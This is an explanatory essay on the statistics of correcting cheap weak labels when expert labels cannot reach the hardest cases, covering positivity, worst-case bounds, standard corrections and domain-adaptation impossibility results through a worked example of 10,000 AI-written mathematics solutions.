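# Correcting weak labels when no trusted labels exist for the hardest cases

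## What trusted labels are for, and why they can miss the hardest cases

Machine-learning systems learn from labeled examples, such as an X-ray marked "fracture" or a solution to a mathematics problem marked "right". Good labels cost money because somebody competent has to look at each case. Most large collections therefore have weak labels, which are cheap but may be wrong. They come from a hurried person, a rule or a less capable model. Trusted labels come from checks reliable enough that people treat the results as true, and there are usually few of them.

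The usual way to combine trusted and weak labels is to have experts label a small part of the pool, which is the full set of cases with weak labels. Comparing the experts' labels with the weak ones on this trusted subset makes it possible to learn a correction, which can be any rule that changes, reweights or discounts weak labels. The correction is then applied to the whole pool. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) did this for image and text classifiers with badly corrupted labels. *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (2019) added a second model that learns to repair the weak labels while the main model trains on the repaired ones. It also explains that neither kind of label is enough alone, because a large network overfits a small clean set and memorizes the noise in a big noisy one.

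Using weak labels without correcting them can make confidence intervals unreliable, even when most of the labels are right. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate, without correcting them. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it 40% of the time.

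### Ten thousand solutions

Suppose an AI model writes 10,000 solutions to mathematics problems, and quick graders mark each one right or wrong. Experts can reliably judge only the easier 7,000, and they have time to check 500 of those, which they pick at random. The 3,000 harder solutions therefore have no trusted labels.

Some invented numbers show what a correction does here. Say the graders mark 80% of the solutions right, among the easier 7,000 and among the harder 3,000 alike. In the trusted subset they marked 400 right, of which the experts confirm 340, and 100 wrong, of which 10 turn out to be right after all. So 350 of the 500 are really right, or 70%. The simplest correction comes from prediction-powered inference, a family of statistical methods that combine many machine predictions with a few real measurements. As Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction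 Powered Inference*, set it out, the estimate is the average prediction plus the average error on the labeled cases:

0.80 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.70

This result is sound for the 7,000 checkable solutions. About 4,900 of them (70%) are right, give or take roughly three percentage points because the experts checked only 500.

We can apply the same correction to all 10,000 solutions, which gives an estimate of 7,000 right solutions, including 2,100 of the uncheckable 3,000. But no trusted label supports the 2,100. Whether half of the hard solutions fooled the graders or hardly any did, the 500 expert verdicts would have been the same. Without a further assumption, we can give only a worst-case range for the hard solutions.

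### The condition behind the correction

Statisticians have a name for what is missing. Let X stand for everything on record about a case before an expert sees it: its topic, its length, the quick grader's mark, whether experts are able to check it. Let Y be 1 if the solution is really right and 0 if it is wrong, and let R be 1 if the case receives a trusted label. Positivity, also known as support overlap, is the condition that

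Pr(R = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x with Pr(X = x) > 0.

This means that every kind of case in the pool had some chance of getting a trusted label. Proofs usually also require that chance to stay above some small fixed number, so a one-in-a-billion chance doesn't count.

Positivity matters because of identification. A quantity is identified if the data and the stated assumptions fix it, so that unlimited data of the same kind would give one answer. The epidemiologists Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, write out the argument for the effects of medical treatments and add that missing data and measurement error depend on the same condition. With "receives a trusted label" in place of "receives the treatment", it runs:

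E[Y] = Σₓ E[Y | X = x] · Pr(X = x)

  = Σₓ E[Y | R = 1, X = x] · Pr(X = x)

In the first line, the overall share of right solutions is the average of the shares within each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. This always holds, but we can't compute it because Y is unknown for most cases. The second line instead uses the share of right solutions among the cases that experts checked, which people can count.

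That substitution takes two assumptions. One is that, within a kind, the experts' choice of cases had nothing to do with which solutions were right (the technical name is exchangeability), and picking at random secures it. The other is positivity. Let x′ be a kind that experts can't check. By the definition of a conditional expectation,

E[Y | R = 1, X = x′] = E[Y · R | X = x′] / Pr(R = 1 | X = x′) = 0/0.

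The expression is the share of right solutions among the uncheckable solutions that experts checked. There are no such solutions, so the expression is undefined. The quantity in the first line, E[Y | X = x′], is still well defined, since each of the 3,000 solutions is either right or wrong, but it is no longer linked to anything an expert can observe.

The same zero turns up in the formulas people actually run. Egami and colleagues correct each label as follows, where g(x) is a model's prediction of the trusted label and π(x) is the known probability that an expert checks a case of that kind:

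corrected label = g(x) + (R / π(x)) · (Y − g(x))

In their illustration, a researcher has 10,000 documents and sends a random 100 to an expert, so π is 0.01 and each error the expert finds counts 100 times, for itself and 99 documents nobody read. In the solutions example, π is 500/7,000 for the checkable cases, so each error counts 14 times. For the uncheckable cases, R and π are both zero, which makes the correction term undefined. If a program skips that term, the result is just g(x), the prediction of a model given trusted labels only for easier work.

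Egami and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds however biased the weak labels are and whatever the quality of g. It requires π to be known and above zero for every document. They call this easy to arrange, and it is for an archive that an expert could read from end to end. They also exclude applications in which documents from the target population aren't available when the experts label.

### Structural gaps and chance gaps

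A kind of case can be missing from the trusted subset for two reasons. The gap is structural if such cases had zero probability of getting a trusted label. It is a chance gap if the probability was above zero but the sample happened to contain none. Zivich and colleagues call these deterministic and stochastic violations of positivity, and treat the first as a problem of identification and the second as a problem of estimation.

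More checking helps only with the second. Suppose 20 of the 7,000 checkable solutions are about knots. A random sample of 500 will miss all of them a little less than a quarter of the time, and a random sample of 1,500 will do so less than 1% of the time. But the experts could check all 7,000 and still have no trusted labels for the 3,000 uncheckable solutions. *Resolution Is Not Accessibility* (2026) gives a small real example, which estimates how often a classifier that sorts pictures of clothing errs on pictures rotated by 20 degrees. Under the paper's stated limit on how far rotated and unrotated pictures can differ, labels for both kinds gave an accurate enough estimate, but no number of labels for unrotated pictures alone did. Unlike the uncheckable solutions, though, the rotated pictures could be labeled.

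The two gaps can look identical in the data. Zivich and colleagues give a table in which all fifteen people in one group took some action, and describe two populations that could have produced it. In one, people of that kind cannot go without the action. In the other, 1% of them go without it. Fifteen people drawn from the second population would all have taken the action about 86% of the time, so the table is unsurprising in either case. We need background knowledge to tell which gap it is.

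A flexible model doesn't solve this problem either, because whether it produces an estimate can depend on a setting the analyst chose. Zivich and colleagues give the example of a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. If each final group in a tree must contain at least ten people, the forest gives a sensible-looking probability for the empty cell. If the minimum is five, the probability can be zero, and the estimate then fails because it requires dividing by zero.

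Structural gaps do seem rare for medical treatments, but the reason doesn't carry over to labels. Ring and Schomaker (2025) argue in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* that true structural gaps are extremely rare because doctors sometimes prescribe a drug they shouldn't and patients don't always follow instructions, so even a forbidden treatment has a tiny chance of being taken. A patient who takes the wrong drug by mistake still gives a real outcome for that drug, whereas an expert who approves a proof she can't follow produces only another weak label.

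Some gaps in trusted labels result from policy and can be closed. A common rule sends a case to an expert only when two ordinary graders disagree, so experts never review cases where the graders agree. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, point out that such a rule needs a floor, a small positive chance of expert review in every group. A floor closes the gap for cases an expert could have judged, but it doesn't help with the 3,000.

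One could try to avoid this problem by defining the true label as whatever the expert panel would decide if it had to. Every case then has a true label that the panel can supply. Chew and Williams define their target this way for subjective tasks, and they acknowledge that a claim about anything objective needs the further assumption that the panel's procedure captures it. The definition is reasonable for judging whether a comment is rude, but when the task is to judge whether a proof is correct, it replaces that question with how a panel would vote on a proof it doesn't understand.

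### Hard to solve and hard to check

A case is beyond human ability to check if nobody available, with the time and tools at hand, can reach a verdict reliable enough to treat as true. This is separate from how hard the problem is to solve. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Wei, compares the two across several tasks. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it does people any good would take years. The difficulty of checking can also change, since a competition problem becomes trivial to check with an answer key.

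So the "easier" 7,000 solutions are those that are easier to check. Some of them may answer very hard problems, and some of the 3,000 harder ones may have been easy for the model to write. Checking difficulty is easy to confuse with solving difficulty, because difficulty scores often measure how frequently people or models solve a problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) had language models check one another's answers and found that accuracy at solving and accuracy at checking correlate strongly across tasks, so solving difficulty is a usable first guess at checking difficulty. But the tasks fell into two clusters. Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle with many constraints to satisfy at once, are far quicker to check than to solve, whereas checking a matrix product or a recalled fact takes roughly the knowledge needed to produce it.

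*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that, on frontier mathematics, models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, though the reverse was true for a few problems. This is mildly encouraging, but both rates were measured against human annotators' verdicts, so the finding covers only mathematics that people were able to check.

Experts can also sometimes confirm that a solution is wrong but not that a solution is right. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares certifying a whole 50-page proof with deciding whether one alleged error in it is real, which is often manageable even when certifying the whole proof is infeasible. An expert could then give trusted labels only to solutions that are wrong. The labelled cases would be a biased selection because they would include no correct solutions, even though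 every faulty solution had a chance of getting a label.

This has quickly become a practical problem. Marro and colleagues describe a "post-comprehension regime", in which people may be unable to verify even a proposed reference answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) states that direct human supervision cannot keep pace with the scale and complexity of what models now produce. There is already a backlog in mathematics, where a committee of five physicists is holding back a 1,147-page proof by an OpenAI model until they are convinced that it is correct, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

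## Finding which cases have no trusted labels, and why

Before correcting anything, we need to know which cases in the pool could never have received a trusted label. The labels alone can't tell us this, so the search starts from how people chose what to check:

1. Write down the rule that decided which cases the experts checked, including what they did with a case they couldn't judge.
2. Mark every case in the pool to which that rule gave no chance.
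3. Count the trusted labels along each feature that affects checking, such as length, topic or difficulty, and along combinations of these features.
4. For each region without labels, decide whether the gap is structural. It helps to ask whether an expert who received such a case tomorrow could judge it reliably.

The experts' refusals are easy to leave out of the rule. In the example of the 10,000 solutions, the experts drew only from the 7,000 they could judge. Suppose they had instead received solutions drawn at random from all 10,000 and handed back the ones they couldn't judge. To reach 500 verdicts, they would have gone through about 714 solutions and handed back about 214. If the file keeps only the verdicts, the checked solutions look like a random sample of all 10,000, and the best evidence of the gap's size is lost.

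Song and colleagues give similar advice about prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form assumes that the labeled and unlabeled cases come from the same population. Analysts can compare the two groups' features but not their true labels, because the true labels of the unlabeled cases are unknown. Song and colleagues therefore want analysts to justify the assumption with the study's design and outside knowledge rather than a statistical test.

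### Could the gap be bad luck?

Suppose nobody remembers the checking rule. We have the 10,000 solutions and 500 trusted labels, none of which fall in the hardest 30% of the pool. If the experts had drawn their 500 at random from the whole pool, the chance of missing that region entirely would have been

0.7⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁷⁷.

For a region that holds only 0.5% of the pool, or 50 solutions, the same calculation gives

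0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.08.

So the small gap could easily be due to chance, especially if we searched for gaps. Among twenty regions of that size, we should expect one or two to be empty.

The first figure shows that the hard solutions were less likely to get an expert check than the others, but not that they had no chance of one. If each of the 3,000 had a 1-in-10,000 chance, the experts would have checked none of them about 74% of the time. At the usual 95% level, finding no checks among 3,000 cases is compatible with any chance up to about 0.1% per case. To learn whether the chance was tiny or zero, and so whether more checks would help, we have to look at the checking rule.

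Software can do part of the search. *Positivity Validation Detection and Explainability via Zero Fraction Multi-Hypothesis Testing* (Wolf, Shabat and Shteingart, 2021) describes an algorithm for finding groups of people who never received some treatment. Applied to labels, it would train a classifier to predict which cases the experts checked, sort the predicted probabilities into 100 bins, and look for bins with only checked or only unchecked cases. It would then test whether each imbalance is too large to be chance, allowing for the number of tests, and fit a decision tree that describes the gap in simple inequalities. Wolf and colleagues tested the algorithm on a software company's email records. They removed from the emailed group everyone whose profile was 1,500 to 1,800 days old and whose last email was less than 50 days ago, and the algorithm recovered that rule.

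This is useful, but the planted gap was of a kind that decision trees describe well. A gap such as "the experts can't follow the argument" may not reduce to a few inequalities. Wolf and colleagues also present the test as a way to detect gaps that more data won't fill, but a significant result can't show that, for the same reason that the 10⁻⁷⁷ result can't.

Gaps are harder to see when there are many features. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 kinds of solution, so 500 labels leave at least 524 kinds empty whatever the rule was, and a structural gap is hidden among hundreds that arose by chance. Counting labels one feature at a time doesn't solve this. If experts can check long algebra proofs and short topology proofs but not long topology proofs, neither the count for long proofs nor the count for topology proofs will reveal the gap. This is another reason to begin with the rule, since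 we can use it to identify the few features worth combining.

### Diagnostics that miss the gap

Logistic regression, a standard choice for predicting whether the experts checked a case, can't return a probability of exactly zero, as Zivich and colleagues point out. So the common shortcut of fitting such a model and looking for predicted probabilities of zero doesn't work with logistic regression.

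For example, suppose the 10,000 solutions are spread evenly along a difficulty score from 0 to 1, and the experts check 500 at random from those below 0.7. A logistic regression on the score gives the hardest 3,000 an average chance of being checked of about 2.2%, which predicts about 67 checks where there were none. Comparing predicted with actual checks in each band of difficulty reveals the error, but looking at the predicted chances alone doesn't. A formula that divides by those chances will still run normally.

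Analysts often inspect the weights next. A checked case's weight is one divided by its predicted chance of being checked. For studies of medical treatments, *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* recommends looking for extreme or highly variable weights. It also recommends checking that stabilized weights, which analysts rescale so that they should average one, have a mean close to one. In our example, every weight is between 9 and 34 and the stabilized mean is 0.93, so the weights look normal even though 30% of the pool is missing.

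Effective sample size has the same blind spot. It is supposed to give the number of cases drawn directly from the target population that would make an estimate equally precise. The usual formula is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of checked case i. If all 500 weights are equal, the ESS is 500, the highest possible value. With the weights from the logistic regression it is still about 437. Both sums run over checked cases only, so the 3,000 hard solutions don't enter either of them.

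In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the approximations behind the effective sample size (ESS) formula and find that it depends only on the weights, not on where the sampled cases lie. One case copied 500 times with equal weights would have an ESS of 500. They also give a rare-event example in which every draw comes from the correct distribution, so the ESS is perfect, yet the relative error in estimating the chance of an extreme value grows without limit as the value becomes more extreme. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) summarizes the usual advice that a low ESS is a sign of a problem, but a high one doesn't prove there is none. A newer measure in *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) catches some redundancy among samples that ESS misses, but it is also calculated only from the samples drawn.

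Some methods make the gap even harder to notice because they choose weights that make the checked cases match the pool on average. In our example, the checked solutions have an average difficulty of 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the pool. Giving more weight to the checked solutions just below 0.7 closes that difference without including any hard ones. *Covariate association eliminating weights*, which proposes a method of this type, warns that the resulting small variance can hide how little information the data contain about the target and how heavily the estimate relies on extrapolation.

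We can better measure support at the cases we want to correct, as Ring and Schomaker do. For each of those cases, they give every observed case a score, which is 1 if the two are identical and falls towards 0 with distance. They call the sum of these scores "effective data points". The analyst chooses the distance at which an observed case carries half as much information as an identical one. If that distance is 0.05, a solution of difficulty 0.35 has about 76 effective data points and one of difficulty 0.85 has about 0.02, which clearly shows the lack of data near 0.85.

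But the result depends heavily on the choice of distance. For analysts without domain knowledge, Ring and Schomaker suggest a half-distance of one standard deviation, which here is 0.29. With that distance, the solution of difficulty 0.85 has about 120 effective data points and looks well supported. Choosing the distance therefore means making an extrapolation assumption, a claim that links uncheckable cases to checkable ones and doesn't come from the trusted labels.

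### Difficulty scores are noisy

We have not yet explained where the difficulty score comes from. A popular source is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and gets a reward for each right answer. Researchers often measure a problem's difficulty by the share of the model's attempts that succeed.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, tested how well such difficulty labels reproduce. They were following up an earlier claim that some hard problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model occasionally solves them but hardly improves on them with training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, five times on 1,023 mathematics problems. They counted a problem as hard if the model solved it at most 10% of the time. With 128 attempts per problem, 292 problems qualified.

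The published procedure for finding "unlearnable" problems kept 74 of these same 292, excluding any problem that earned no reward in at least one of the five training runs. When Chakma and colleagues excluded a problem only if it earned no reward in any of the five, 228 remained. Using a single run left between 145 and 150. The number kept therefore depended far more on how the runs were combined than on which run was used.

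They also estimated how many attempts per problem are needed to get a reproducible set of hard problems. They measured agreement between two evaluations by dividing the number of problems rated hard in both by the number rated hard in at least one. Using a statistical model, they estimate that agreement is 0.63 with 8 attempts per problem, 0.73 with 16 and 0.88 with 128. They project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts and reaching 0.95 would take 2,111. To test the model, they fixed two predictions in advance, 0.81 for 40 attempts and 0.84 for 64. The measured values were 0.85 and 0.87, both within the predicted intervals.

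Most of the disagreement comes from chance. Two rounds of 32 attempts by the same model agreed at 0.80, hardly better than the 0.75 between models from different training runs. The disagreement is concentrated near the 10% threshold, where chance can easily change the label. With 8 attempts, a success rate of "at most 10%" means no successes, so a problem that the model solves 5% of the time is labeled hard only about 66% of the time, while one that it solves 20% of the time still gets that label about 17% of the time.

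The published procedure removed 218 problems because they had yielded no reward in training, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. Similarly, an expert may be able to reach a verdict on a solution even if none has so far.

The exact numbers apply to one small model, one set of problems and one threshold. Chakma and colleagues also found that training can tolerate noisy difficulty labels. Two definitions that removed very different amounts of training signal produced models less than one percentage point apart in accuracy, although the experiment couldn't reliably detect differences that small. These results concern how hard problems are for a model to solve, which Kordi and colleagues found correlates only weakly with how hard they are for people. So I would not use a success rate from 8 or 16 attempts to decide which cases people can check. Asking several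 experts whether they can judge each case in a sample, and recording the share who say yes, is more informative.

### Mistaken checks near the boundary

Even a perfect difficulty score wouldn't give a sharp boundary at 0.7. Some experts can follow proofs that others can't, and some questions take a week to settle rather than an hour. The chance of a reliable verdict therefore falls gradually across a band of cases. The band moves when experts get better tools, such as software that verifies formal proofs, so a record of the checking rule should include who did the checking, how long they had and what tools they used. Random audits of hard cases, with extra time for each, can help locate the band.

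Experts will sometimes be confident but wrong about cases within the band, and their wrong verdicts then enter the trusted subset. A few such verdicts can make a structural gap look like a region with sparse coverage. Wolf and colleagues allow for a similar problem in their test, where classification errors can put a few cases into a region that is really empty. They suggest treating counts below some threshold as noise.

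The damage can be large because each label can stand for many cases. Suppose the experts overreach by judging 10 of the 3,000 hard solutions, and approve all 10 when only 4 of them are right. Each verdict represents 300 solutions, compared with 14 in the checkable region. The corrected estimate is then that all 3,000 hard solutions are right, and the usual standard error for the hard group is zero because the ten verdicts agree.

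The mistakes probably won't cancel out either, because an argument that fools a quick grader can also fool an expert. Suppose the graders mark 40 of the 50 solutions in the band right, but only 20 of those are right, and they correctly mark the other 10 wrong. If the experts catch half of the graders' 20 mistakes, the correction lowers the estimated share of right solutions from 80% to 60%, when the true share is 40%. The experts' labels in this band are also the trusted labels closest to the uncheckable cases, so anyone who extrapolates a trend in the graders' errors to harder solutions will rely most on the worst labels.

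A second expert who repeats the check without seeing the first verdict will catch slips, but not mistakes that both experts make. It seems safer to count doubtful cases as uncheckable. That throws away some good labels and leaves more of the pool uncorrected, but we can see both losses, whereas a false trusted label biases the correction without leaving a sign in the data.

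## What the labels leave undetermined about uncheckable cases

Suppose we know that the 3,000 hard solutions could never have received a trusted label. How much can we learn about them from the 500 trusted labels on easier solutions?

Suppose the quick graders do somewhat better than before, but again mark 80% of the solutions right in both groups. Of the 500 solutions in the trusted subset, the experts confirm 370 of the 400 that the graders marked right, and find that 10 of the 100 marked wrong are actually right. The weak labels therefore have 40 mistakes on this subset, which makes them 92% accurate. Assume for now that they are also exactly 92% accurate on all 7,000 checkable solutions. We want to know how accurate they are over the whole pool.

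### Two worlds that produce the same data

In World A, all 3,000 weak labels on the hard solutions are right, and in World B they are all wrong. Everything else is the same in both worlds, including the graders' marks, the 500 cases the experts chose and the verdicts they reached.

In the earlier notation, an analyst sees X (the record, including the weak label) and R (whether there is a trusted label) for every case, but sees the truth Y only where R is 1. The full record of a case is therefore (X, R, R·Y). For a hard solution, R is 0, so R·Y is 0 whether the solution is right or wrong. Each of the 10,000 records is therefore the same in both worlds.

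Any method that works only from these records must give the same answer in both worlds (or the same spread of answers, if it uses random numbers). But the true accuracies differ:

World A: 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.944

World B: 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.644

So any single estimate is wrong by at least 15 percentage points in one of the worlds. Correcting individual labels is no easier, because a corrected label for a hard solution matches the truth in exactly one world. The mistakes in World A and World B therefore add up to 3,000, and every method makes at least 1,500 in one of them, which is as many as tossing a coin would make on average.

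The proof doesn't need a case as extreme as World B, where the graders approve 2,400 wrong solutions and reject 600 right ones. Any accuracy between 0% and 100% on the hard solutions is consistent with the same records, and a low accuracy can arise naturally. If the model can't solve any of the hard problems, so that all 3,000 of its solutions are wrong, graders who mark 80% of them right are accurate only 20% of the time, and accuracy over the pool is 70.4%. Assuming that the graders do at least as well as a coin flip on hard solutions would rule this out, but the trusted labels don't support that assumption.

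In mathematics, the text of a proof determines whether it is correct, and the text is part of X, so only one of the two worlds is logically possible. A good enough mathematician could find out which by reading the proofs, but would be using knowledge that the 500 labels didn't supply and that, by assumption, nobody available has. For questions that the record doesn't settle even in principle, such as whether a new diet will improve people's health, both worlds are logically possible.

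### The worst-case range

We can still say something about the pool. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, works out what follows when some outcomes are missing, as when people decline to report their income in a survey. Let A be 1 if a weak label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let C be 1 for a checkable case and 0 for an uncheckable one. Then

E[A] = E[A | C = 1] · Pr(C = 1) + E[A | C = 0] · Pr(C = 0).

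The data fix three of the four numbers on the right: 0.92, 0.7 and 0.3. The fourth, the accuracy on uncheckable cases, can be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

0.644 ≤ E[A] ≤ 0.944.

This is the identified range. Every value in it is possible, so we can't narrow it without an assumption. It is 30 points wide because 30% of the pool is uncheckable.

More labels for easy cases hardly narrow the range. With 500 trusted labels, the 92% estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, which moves each end of the range by about 1.7 points and gives a cautious interval of 62.7% to 96.1%. Checking the other 6,500 easy solutions would remove that margin, but the range would still run from 64.4% to 94.4%. Manski makes the general point that larger samples make existing inferences more precise, but new kinds of inference need new knowledge or a new way of collecting data.

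The range depends on which solutions we ask about. The experts found 380 of 500 solutions right, or 76%, which puts the share of right solutions in the whole pool between 53.2% and 83.2%. For the 3,000 hard solutions alone, the range is 0% to 100%, so the trusted labels give no information about that share.

It also matters that a label can only be right or wrong. Suppose the experts instead estimated how much money each faulty solution would cost its user, with no upper limit. A few enormous losses among the hard solutions could then raise the average without limit, but we could still bound the median. If every hard solution costs more than every easy one, the median of all 10,000 is about the cost of the 5,000th of the 7,000 easy solutions, ranked from lowest cost to highest. If every hard solution costs less, it is about the cost of the 2,000th. So the pool's median lies between the 29th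 and 71st percentiles of the costs the experts can measure. This is a special case of a result that Manski gives.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, use the same reasoning to estimate how well a decision rule would do from data collected under a different rule. They split the rule's performance into a part that the data identify and a part that the data don't, then estimate the first and bound the second. Assuming only that outcomes lie between fixed limits, they get a version of the bounds in Manski's *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (1990). Assuming that outcomes change gradually from case to case narrows the bounds.

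A standard correction gives a very different impression. It applies the error rate among checked cases everywhere, and reports an accuracy of 92% with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. That interval is less than five points wide, compared with 30 for the worst-case range. With 2,000 trusted labels the margin falls to 1.2 points, although the estimate could still be 27.6 points too high.

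The extra precision comes from assuming that E[A | C = 0] equals E[A | C = 1]. Manski points out that this kind of data can never refute such an assumption, because the unknown accuracy could always equal the known one. The data can't confirm it either, so the correction's success on held-out checkable solutions is no evidence for the 92%. Manski warns that research can turn into advocacy here, because people who have the same data can argue from different assumptions with nothing to settle the matter.

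### How standard corrections fill the gap

More elaborate corrections have the same problem. Khan and colleagues note that reweighting cases, predicting missing outcomes and combining the two all require positivity. When positivity fails, the values for the hard solutions have to come from something else, which is worth identifying.

Importance weighting counts each checked case once for every case it stands for. With π(x) as the chance that the experts check a case of kind x, and N as the size of the pool,

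estimated accuracy = (1/N) · Σ Rᵢ Aᵢ / π(Xᵢ).

For the easier solutions π is 1/14, so the 460 correct weak labels count as 6,440. For the hard ones the term is 0/0, and a program that skips it treats every hard label as wrong and gets 6,440/10,000, or 64.4%. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, 7,000, instead of N. This gives 92%, which amounts to assuming the hard labels are exactly as accurate as the easy ones. When positivity holds, the two versions differ little in large samples, but here they differ by 27.6 points.

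Error-rate matrices work by recording how often the graders mark a solution right when it is right (t₁) and when it is wrong (t₀). If p is the true share of right solutions in a group, then

Pr(marked right) = t₁p + t₀(1 − p), so p = (Pr(marked right) − t₀) / (t₁ − t₀).

In the trusted subset, t₁ is 370/380, or 0.974, and t₀ is 30/120, or 0.25. If both rates are the same for hard solutions, the formula needs no trusted labels for them and gives p = (0.80 − 0.25)/(0.974 − 0.25) = 0.76. In World B, t₁ is 0 and t₀ is 1 for hard solutions, so the formula gives 0.20. The data can occasionally refute the assumption that the rates are the same. If the graders had marked only 20% of the hard solutions right, p would be about −7%, which is impossible. The 80% in our example gives a possible value, so it doesn't refute the assumption.

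Prediction-powered inference now gives an estimate of 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76 for the share of right solutions. The 0.80 comes from all 10,000 solutions, but the correction of −0.04 comes only from the kind that experts can check. Without positivity, we have to assume that the average error is the same among the hard solutions as among the checkable ones. In World A the true share is 77.2%, so the estimate is close. In World B it is 59.2%, so the estimate is 16.8 points too high, yet the usual margin of error is about 2.5 points in both worlds.

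Doubly robust estimators use both a model g(x) that predicts the trusted label and an estimate π̂(x) of the chance of a check. The formula is the one that Egami and colleagues use, with π̂ in place of a known π. Let μ(x) be the true share of right solutions among cases of kind x. The average error of the corrected labels for that kind is then

(1 − π(x)/π̂(x)) · (g(x) − μ(x)).

The product is zero if either π̂ or g is correct, which is why people call the method doubly robust. But π is zero for a hard solution, so the first factor equals 1 for any positive π̂, and all of g's error remains. The logistic regression that gave hard solutions a 2.2% chance of a check would let the program run but would not reduce this error. The accuracy of the result for hard solutions then depends on how well g predicts a kind of case for which it had no trusted labels.

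Some corrections change the weak labels directly. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, look for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that makes the retrained model agree with the trusted labels. In their toy example, the training data record which graduates a ministry hired and are biased against one group. Two trusted cases are enough to flag many of the biased labels, because the model generalizes from the trusted cases to similar ones. If relabeling the hard solutions barely affects the model's predictions for easy ones, the smallest change mostly leaves the hard labels alone, which amounts to choosing World A. Zhang and colleagues send the flagged labels to an expert to check, which isn't possible for the 3,000.

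Using a fitted model to fill the gap has the same weakness. Zivich and colleagues explain that using a statistical model to predict for combinations nobody observed requires assuming that the model's built-in restrictions are correct. Manski describes how economists, from the 1970s, handled missing outcomes with models that assumed a normal distribution for the unobserved influences on both the outcome and the chance of observing it. Several later papers found that the estimates were sensitive to errors in that assumption.

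If a model is wrong about the cases we can check, we can find out by checking more of them. Manski calls an error outside those cases "inherently not detectable". Two models may agree on every easy solution and disagree on every hard one. In Manski's view, we can choose between their extrapolations only by judging how plausible each model is or by collecting new data where their predictions differ.

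### What learning theory rules out

A better algorithm might learn something from the hard solutions, since we have their texts. Theorists study this question as domain adaptation, where a learner gets labeled cases from a source and unlabeled cases from a target, and has to predict the target's labels. In our example, the checkable solutions are the source and the hard ones are the target.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that people use to justify this:

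- Covariate shift: a case of a given kind has the same chance of each label in the source and the target.
- Similar cases: the source and target contain nearly the same mix of cases, ignoring labels.
- A shared rule: some rule in the family the learner is considering has a low error on both.

They prove that covariate shift together with either one of the other two assumptions is not enough. In both theorems there are sources and targets where, for any algorithm and any amount of data, some labeling of the target meets the assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of mislabeling half or more of the target cases. Earlier work had shown that the second and third assumptions together are enough, so covariate shift is redundant when both hold.

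The proof uses the two-worlds argument. The source occupies the odd-numbered points in a row of evenly spaced points, and the target occupies the even-numbered ones. Any stretch of the row contains nearly the same share of the source as of the target, so the two distributions are very similar. All the source labels are 0. The target labels are all 0 in one world and all 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point belongs to both groups. The learner receives the same data either way, so its error rates on the target in the two worlds add up to 100%. Even the labels of target cases right beside labeled ones are therefore undetermined, unless we also assume that neighbors have similar labels.

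Covariate shift is easy to accept for the 10,000 solutions, since whether a proof is right doesn't depend on whether an expert could have checked it. But it doesn't help, because no hard solutions have trusted labels to carry over. The assumption of similar cases is false here, since hard solutions make up the whole target and none of the source. We can't test the remaining assumption, a shared rule, without trusted labels for hard solutions, and Ben-David and colleagues show that it is too weak even when combined with covariate shift.

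They also show that reweighting can backfire, using a pair of examples that I'll restate with specific numbers. Source cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their labels are all 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where they are 0. The target cases all lie between 0.9 and 1. The learner must choose a cutoff and label everything below it 1 and everything above it 0. Without reweighting, the best cutoff is 0.7, which mislabels only a tenth of the source cases and labels every target case 0. Reweighting the source to resemble the target moves the cutoff to 1, so every target case is labeled 1. This corrects every target prediction if the true target labels are 1, but makes every one wrong if they are 0. The learner sees the same data in both examples, so it can't detect that the covariate shift assumption fails in the second.

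Error bounds have the same limitation. In a university lecture, Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives one for a learner without target labels. It says that, with high probability, the learner's error on the target is at most the best achievable error plus

2C·√(VC(H)/n) + 2E|f₁(X) − f₀(X)| + 2d(P₁, P₀).

The first term is the extra error from learning with only n source labels, where C is a constant and VC(H) measures how flexible the family of rules is. The second measures how much the chance of each label differs between source and target for the same kind of case. The third is twice the largest difference between any set of cases' probability under the source and its probability under the target. Only the first term shrinks as n grows. With the whole pool as the target, the largest such difference is 0.3, so the bound would allow 60 percentage points of extra error even with unlimited source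 labels and a second term of zero. With just the hard solutions as the target, the third term is 2, and the bound is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

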